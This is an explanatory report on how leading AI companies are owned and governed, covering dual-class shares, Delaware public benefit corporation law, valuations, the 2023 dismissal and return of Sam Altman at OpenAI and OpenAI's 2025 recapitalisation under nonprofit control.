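# Ownership, Control and Mission at Leading AI Companies

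## How companies are owned and controlled, and what a valuation changes

OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) are among the companies building the most capable AI systems. They say they exist to benefit humanity, and they need more private capital than almost any business before them. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with unusual legal structures that give people who do not stand to profit power over people who do. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, both larger listed companies whose founders hold a far larger share of the votes than of the stock.

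Whether any of these arrangements can hold a company to its mission depends partly on company law: who appoints the directors, what duties they owe, and who can sue them. It also depends on how much the company is worth, since a board that could easily halt a small company's product may find it very hard to do the same at a trillion-dollar company.

### Economic rights, votes and board seats

A share of stock normally carries both economic and voting rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to dividends, if the company pays any, and to part of the proceeds if someone buys the company or it winds up. Voting rights let the holder vote on the few decisions that the law reserves for stockholders, chiefly mergers, changes to the company's charter and the election of directors. The board of directors controls most other decisions. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large commitments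 and decides whether a merger reaches a stockholder vote. The power to choose directors therefore matters more than any other vote and is worth treating as a separate right.

A charter can pull these rights apart by creating share classes, which are categories of stock with their own votes and economic rights. Take an invented company with seven directors and three classes:

| Class | Shares | Economic claim | General votes | Directors chosen |
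| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 90 million | 90% | 90 million (47%) | None on their own |
| Founders | 10 million | 10% | 100 million (53%), at ten a share | 3 |
| Guardian | 1 | None | None | 4 |

The investors own nine-tenths of the company's value, but the founders can outvote them on any issue. The guardian has no financial stake in the company, but it fills four of the seven board seats, and boards decide by majority.

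Control of this kind has limits. In Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, a charter amendment ordinarily starts with a board resolution and then needs a majority of the outstanding voting stock. The guardian's directors can therefore refuse to propose an amendment abolishing the guardian's share, and the founders can vote down any amendment those directors do propose. Much then depends on whether the detailed terms let anyone else remove the guardian's directors, and whether they let a large enough majority of stockholders retire the guardian's share.

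Anthropic's Class T stock is a real counterpart to the guardian class. It has no economic rights but elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' class resembles SpaceX's Class B, which carries ten votes per share under the terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October 2026. Class B therefore makes up 39% of the shares and about 87% of the votes. Its holders also have the right to elect a majority of the board.

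Such splits used to be rare. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one share class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that concentrated votes cause good returns, because founders of unusually promising companies are also best able to insist on keeping control.

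### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. An organization's legal form determines whose interests or which purpose its directors must serve.

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors owe their duty to the company and its stockholders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note on a then-new statute, describes the traditional duty as one to maximise stockholder value. In practice directors have wide latitude, because courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. A board can fund safety research, or hold back a product, if it can plausibly connect the choice to the company's long-run value. The board has less latitude when it sells control of the company for cash, because Delaware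 courts then expect directors to seek the best price reasonably available, whatever the buyer plans to do with the mission.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose stockholders can receive its profits. But its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both PBCs.

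A charity has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose, and they commonly choose their own successors. Because no owner can object if they stray from that purpose, the attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, supervises them on the public's behalf. Charitable assets must stay committed to charitable ends, so nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies had to account for the value they took with them. When a charity controls a company, the two boards have different duties. The OpenAI Foundation's directors must use their power over OpenAI Group for the charitable purpose, while OpenAI Group's own directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others the company affects, and its public benefit.

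### The Delaware statute

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, collected in the Delaware Code under *Public Benefit Corporations*, contain everything that distinguishes a public benefit corporation (PBC) from an ordinary corporation. These short sections leave directors more freedom than the name might suggest.

Under section 362, a PBC must name one or more specific public benefits in its charter. Almost anything can qualify, because a public benefit is defined as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The listed examples range from artistic to technological effects. No regulator checks whether a benefit is ambitious or precise enough. Anthropic's is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit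 of humanity".

Section 363 in Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to approve before an ordinary corporation could become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a PBC could stop being one. Delaware's legislature repealed both requirements in 2020. The ordinary procedure for charter amendments now applies to both changes, so a board and a bare majority of the voting stock can drop the public benefit unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. PBC status alone therefore gives the public benefit little protection. Section 363 now only bans mergers between a PBC and a nonprofit nonstock corporation, the usual Delaware form for a charity, so a charity cannot simply merge into a PBC.

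Section 365(a) sets out the balancing duty but doesn't weight or rank the interests involved, so a board could give the mission 90% of its attention or 10% and claim to have balanced. Section 365(b) protects directors in two ways. They owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue them for neglecting the mission, though that person may still have ordinary claims against the company, such as for a defective product. Directors also satisfy their duty to stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test few decisions would fail.

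Section 365(c) further reduces directors' legal risk. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, failing to balance competing interests counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest. Owning stock does not by itself create such a conflict, so a director with a large holding can still vote on how much profit to give up. A plaintiff who won would probably get a court order but no damages from the directors.

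Under section 367, stockholders of a PBC can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own at least the lesser of 2% and shares with a market value of $2 million. Stockholders of a traditional corporation need no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf, according to OpenCasebook, an online legal textbook.

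The difference is enormous for a large company. OpenAI completed a funding round at a valuation of $852 billion in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Treating all shares as equal in price:

- Before listing, plaintiffs need 2% × $852 billion, or about $17 billion of stock.
- After listing, they need the lesser of $17 billion and $2 million. That is $2 million, or roughly 0.0002% of the company.

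Listing would lower the ownership threshold by a factor of about 8,500. The $2 million threshold applies to any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, because 2% of such a company is worth more than $2 million. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, the threshold would be 24,097 shares, which a pension fund or a long-serving employee could easily hold.

Before a listing, the only people who can enforce the balance in court are those with billions of dollars at stake in the company's profits. Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round at an $852 billion valuation, which buys about 3.5%, enough for either to sue alone. It isn't obvious that they would ever want to sue for more attention to the mission. The same section would also let them argue that the board had given their financial interests too little weight. Reporting duties do not fill the gap, because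 section 366 requires a statement on the public benefit only to stockholders, at least every two years, and the company sets its own standards of measurement.

### How a funding round sets a valuation

A private company has no market price. It gets a valuation when investors agree to buy new shares at some price, and everyone then multiplies that price by the total number of shares. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds the cash:

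post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) put OpenAI's pre-money value at $730 billion. The round eventually raised $122 billion, which brought the value to $852 billion and gave the new investors a 14.3% stake. Everyone else suffered dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Someone with 10% before the round had 8.6% after it. On paper that person lost no money, since 10% of $730 billion and 8.6% of $852 billion are both about $73 billion, but they did lose voting weight. This is why it matters that some special share classes keep a fixed share of the vote or a fixed number of board seats however much stock the company issues later.

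A valuation is negotiated, often in the sale of a small share of the company. In September 2026, investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company took in a first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion on 6 November. Buyers of less than 1% of OpenAI thus set the valuation of the whole company. Demand at that price was limited. OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investor interest fell short, and the round was still open on 1 December, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

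OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after raising $122 billion, but it has received at most $122 billion in cash from that round. Of the $50 billion that Amazon pledged, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The other $730 billion of the valuation is an estimate of what the existing shares would be worth at the price new investors paid, and no one could sell them all at that price.

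Share terms can widen the gap between a company's valuation and what its shares are worth. Investors in private companies often have a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or wound up. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up, giving a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and the company later sells for $300 million. An ordinary 10% stake would bring $30 million. With a preference for the original investment, the investor receives $100 million and the other shareholders divide the remaining $200 million. The $1 billion valuation was calculated as if all the shares were equally valuable, but the investor's shares were worth more because of the preference. Such preferences usually disappear when the company lists on a stock exchange and the investors' shares convert into ordinary stock.

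A company receives no money from a tender offer, an organised sale before a listing in which staff or early holders sell their shares to investors. A public offering can include both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by their holders. Anthropic (2026) announced at the closing of its November 2026 offering that the sale had raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing holders who sold shares received the rest.

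Once a company is listed, the market sets its valuation, which changes daily. Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion post-money. At the close of its first day of trading, 19 November, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026). By 4 December its shares stood about 45% above the offering price, according to the Fortune article "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026). That implies a valuation near $2.2 trillion.

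### How a high valuation reaches the boardroom

This changes what directors risk when they use their powers under the company's charter, but it doesn't change the charter itself.

Investors who put in very large sums can attach conditions. OpenAI's board can keep the company private, but it would then forgo $35 billion from Amazon unless the company reaches the milestone. Investors can also exert pressure through the share price, without any contract. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. A company that must keep selling shares would then raise less each time. Academic critics go further. Fortune (2026) described a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", which is that guardians with power to override investors will harm those investors and also defeat their own mission. The name comes from the independent directors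 whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. So far there is little market evidence of a heavy discount. Anthropic warned in its filing that public shareholders would generally be unable to affect any vote, and buyers still took more than $90 billion of its stock.

Staff wealth affects control differently, because employees can leave. Those with most of their savings in company stock have a strong reason to resist a decision that would halve its price, and a board that loses its researchers may have little left to govern. Tender offers and listings weaken this pressure somewhat by letting staff turn shares into cash and spread their risk. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with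 about $4 billion. The pledges reduce how much the founders personally gain from their shares, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price.

A high valuation can also make stopping expensive. A company that can raise money at a trillion-dollar valuation can sign contracts on the same scale, and it still owes the money if the board halts a product. According to reports collected by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July 2026 and annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of September. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found that Anthropic had $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz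 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted compute commitments more broadly and put them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the smaller figure equals about six years of revenue at that pace and the larger about twelve.

These ratios overstate the difficulty of a short pause. The payments are due over many years, and if a board delays a new model, the company can keep selling its old ones. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the listing raised more. A long halt to sales would be harder, and either company would probably have to renegotiate its contracts to get through one.

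The firms on the other side of those contracts are often shareholders too. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. A table of voting power would understate these companies' influence, because they make or rent out the hardware that Anthropic runs on. Google also competes with Anthropic. A supplier that can delay a shipment or reprice a contract has leverage that doesn't appear in any charter, and one that also owns stock has a second reason to want its customer to keep growing. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025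 revenue of $18.67 billion.

### The four companies in December 2026

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026. OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors, are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. The figure for xAI covers all of SpaceX, including rockets and satellites, and is the target that The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported two months before the listing.

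| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Latest valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, a Delaware PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation, through its Class N shares | $1.25 trillion (private round, 6 November 2026; still open on 1 December) |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority; the co-founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on the other seats | About $1.75 trillion (close on 19 November 2026); near $2.2 trillion at the price of 4 December |
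| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; the founders hold ten-vote shares | None of its own |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation listed on Nasdaq | Holders of SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares, chiefly Elon Musk, elect a majority of SpaceX's board | $1.75 trillion for all of SpaceX (target for the June 2026 listing, reported in April 2026) |

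## OpenAI's profit cap and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several colleagues founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI relied on donors. They pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives*.

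By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never be enough. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems also used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Hiring was also a problem, because a charity couldn't offer researchers shares as a company could. People who later opposed Altman accepted this reasoning too. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and he lost. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary (The American Bazaar, 2026).

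### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new partnership, OpenAI LP, which employed most of its roughly 100 staff. The partnership could take investors' money and give employees something like start-up equity, but the OpenAI nonprofit controlled it. OpenAI later added more companies to this structure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a nonprofit that owned a management company, which controlled the operating business. A holding company for employees, investors and the nonprofit owned most of that business, and Microsoft had a minority interest. A share of the profits did not give employees or investors a vote on the nonprofit's directors.

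The 2019 terms also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

Profits were to flow in a set order:

1. The company could reinvest everything it earned until it had built AGI, so investors had no right to a payment in any particular year.
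2. Whatever the company did pay out went to investors and employees, until each reached an agreed cap.
3. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion, the example TechCrunch gave when OpenAI announced the structure. The table shows how the cap would divide three possible payouts on that investment.

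| Payout without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", as *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes. Under an eight-fold cap, the same $10 million could return at most $80 million. Microsoft, which agreed to invest in July 2019, was not part of the 100-fold round, according to Fortune (2019).

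OpenAI later loosened the terms so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to The Economist. If those increases compounded, a 100-fold cap would double in under four years and pass 600-fold in ten, so it would eventually do little to limit a long-term investor's returns. OpenAI abolished the caps in its October 2025 recapitalisation, before the increases had made much difference.

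Even at its strictest, the cap redirected money only if OpenAI became enormously successful. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to an investor as it would have been at any other start-up. Employees and investors therefore had the usual reasons to want fast growth and a high valuation, and in 2023 they also had a share sale coming up.

Microsoft's licences covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached it. Investors were not supposed to earn any return from AGI. Even before that point, OpenAI could license its technology but was not obliged to. Greg Brockman, then its chairman and chief technology officer, told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI would refuse any licence contrary to its mission.

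OpenAI's paperwork for investors opened with a large purple box stating that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A later operating agreement advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes another clause that ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit. This went further than the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit with other interests. On paper, the nonprofit's board could wipe out investors' stakes if the mission required it.

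### 17 to 22 November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, three directors had recently left and six remained. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three had no equity in it: McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting, so the three outsiders needed the support of one insider to remove a director.

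Sutskever said in sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman over a video call, minutes before they told the public. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024), had almost no notice.

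Investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold and indicated it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. That Sunday, Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman* that the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought it ominous that investors might overpower the board.

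The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI, but the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed most in favor. Toner disputed this in a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not set up the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

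On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted them back, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

Microsoft responded by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and was ready to take the rest of OpenAI's staff. On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

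The directors agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman, and by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us" and said the company had not lost a single employee. Thrive's share sale also went ahead.

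### The case against Altman

The board had much more material than its announcement suggested. At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to shut down the discussions. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which humanity's future depended.

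The memo was long but poorly verified. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever checked little of what she told him. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was in dispute, and he later realised that he didn't know Altman's position either. When asked why he had not approached the people his memo named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but he did not know whether anyone had.

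Murati has since backed the core of the accusation under oath. In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she said Altman had told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she also said Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

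Toner similarly testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, with no single decisive act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which had not surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little. In 2024 she had said that Altman hid his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund from the board and gave it inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

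The law firm WilmerHale conducted the only formal inquiry, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their statement of 17 November had accurately described their decision and reasons. It also concluded that they had rushed the decision without giving key stakeholders notice, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

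That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board doesn't need to show that it had no choice but to dismiss a chief executive, and loss of trust is a common reason for dismissal. The inquiry's independence is also open to question, because Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, chose the firm and oversaw its work. OpenAI never released a full written report.

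WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Murati's story about the safety board is compatible with this finding if the directors saw that episode as evidence of dishonesty and did not think the model itself was dangerous. Unless WilmerHale missed something major, the finding rules out the popular theory that the board fired Altman to stop a particular technical breakthrough. The directors were trying to protect their ability to supervise OpenAI, which depended on getting accurate information from its chief executive.

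### Why the board gave way

No investor, employee or supplier could vote the directors out, so they still had their full legal power when they agreed to go. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "raw money power" for overcoming the nonprofit's safeguards, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Thrive's condition gave every employee who planned to sell shares a personal reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft's job offers meant that employees could threaten to quit without risking unemployment.

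Microsoft's offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding out. They controlled a legal entity, but most of its value lay in researchers who were free to leave. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees, while those who left continued their research at Microsoft, outside its control.

During the crisis, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a strong case under the founding documents, which put the mission above the company's financial interests. But it's hard to see how moving nearly the whole staff to Microsoft would have served the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI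 would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

Money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, though. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first evening, well before Microsoft made its offer, and quitting did nothing obvious to protect the value of their shares. They seem to have acted more out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at how the board had treated him. Shear's behaviour is stronger evidence, because the directors had chosen him and he had only just arrived. He threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. If they had not convinced him, it isn't surprising that the staff doubted them too.

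The evidence that the board prepared badly is even stronger, because some of it comes from Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale also found that the directors did not foresee that their decision would destabilise the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go.

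A more careful board could have secured Murati's support, briefed Microsoft and prepared examples it could publish. It could also have waited for the tender offer to close, so that employees already had their money when the news came. That would have removed some of the financial pressure, so money had as much influence as it did partly because the board planned poorly.

A better explanation might not have been enough, and the best evidence is how Murati and Sutskever acted. She had supplied the screenshots and he had written the memo, so both knew the allegations better than almost anyone. Yet she was working for Altman's return within two days, and he signed the employees' letter within three. They believed Altman was dishonest but were not willing to let the company fall apart.

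Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. That may well be true, but he had a great deal at stake. He put his holding at about $7 billion in 2026, ABC7 News reports. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His decision to sign fits a financial motive as well as it fits his stated concern for OpenAI's survival.

The other employees' reasons are even harder to establish. They may have signed out of loyalty, doubt about the board, the hope of selling shares, or fear. Toner has said that many employees expected retaliation if they failed to support Altman. Signing also became easier as the number of signatures grew. Because the board gave in, nobody had to carry out the threat. The 97% figure therefore shows how much pressure the directors faced, but not how many people would have left.

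Better data could narrow down the explanations. If employees with no shares to sell signed as quickly as colleagues who stood to make millions, money would look less important. A surge of signatures after Microsoft's offer would suggest that a safe alternative mattered more than loyalty. No one has published such data, and three years later the causes of the crisis "remain contested" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The evidence so far best supports the explanation that staff could leave together for Microsoft and the board had given them little reason to stay. The share sale added to the pressure, but nobody has shown that the outcome would have been different without it.

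In return for the outgoing directors' departure, D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation. Altman was off the board for less than four months. The new directors restored his seat in March 2024, on the same day they published the summary of WilmerHale's findings.

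## OpenAI's restructuring of 2025 and its first year

In October 2024, seven months after Altman regained his board seat, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a similar condition for leading a much larger round in 2025. OpenAI risked losing $20 billion of SoftBank's money if it did not restructure by the end of that year, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*.

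The nonprofit's board could still reject a restructuring, but doing so could now cost OpenAI more than $25 billion, and the company needed far more than that for computing power.

### The 2024 plan and its reversal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The OpenAI nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation and hired staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder. Reports in January 2025 put its planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts this at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used.

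OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged, and later hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

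Both attorneys general heard from organised opponents. Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, published an open letter in April 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, campaigned in California, and Musk was already suing OpenAI. The main objection was that OpenAI had created its commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for a charitable mission and now proposed to free the subsidiary from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the business, since they had it only through the nonprofit.

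On 5 May 2025, OpenAI backed down and said the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, though it still planned to remove the profit caps. Jennings' office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted a defence against a takeover. In February 2025, the Financial Times had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off an unsolicited bid from Musk. Such rights would let the nonprofit overrule investors and would also protect sitting directors from them.

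Negotiations continued until the autumn. In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The same month, the attorneys general used the review to press OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, citing "serious concerns", as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports. SoftBank's deadline probably gave the attorneys general more leverage, because even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win could have delayed the recapitalisation, an exchange of its existing ownership claims for new ones, past the end of the year. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025 and completed the recapitalisation the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group.

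### Who controls OpenAI Group

The Foundation's control comes from a share class called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds this stock, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change the statement of its mission in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that works as its charter;
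- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for Class B stock, create shares that vote on directors;
- alter its certificate or bylaws in ways that single out Class N for worse treatment;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines.

Other shareholders can push back only by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three of OpenAI Group's nine directors, and the Foundation appoints the replacements.

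Such a vote would have been very hard to win at the ownership levels of October 2025, when the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Assuming every share counts equally, if the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of 67% of all shares would have had to support it. That is about nine in ten of the shares the Foundation didn't own, so the removal could not have passed without Microsoft. Not For Private Gain is still right that the power matters. A director who expects investors to try to remove them for favouring the mission may hesitate to favour it, even if the Foundation would appoint a similar replacement.

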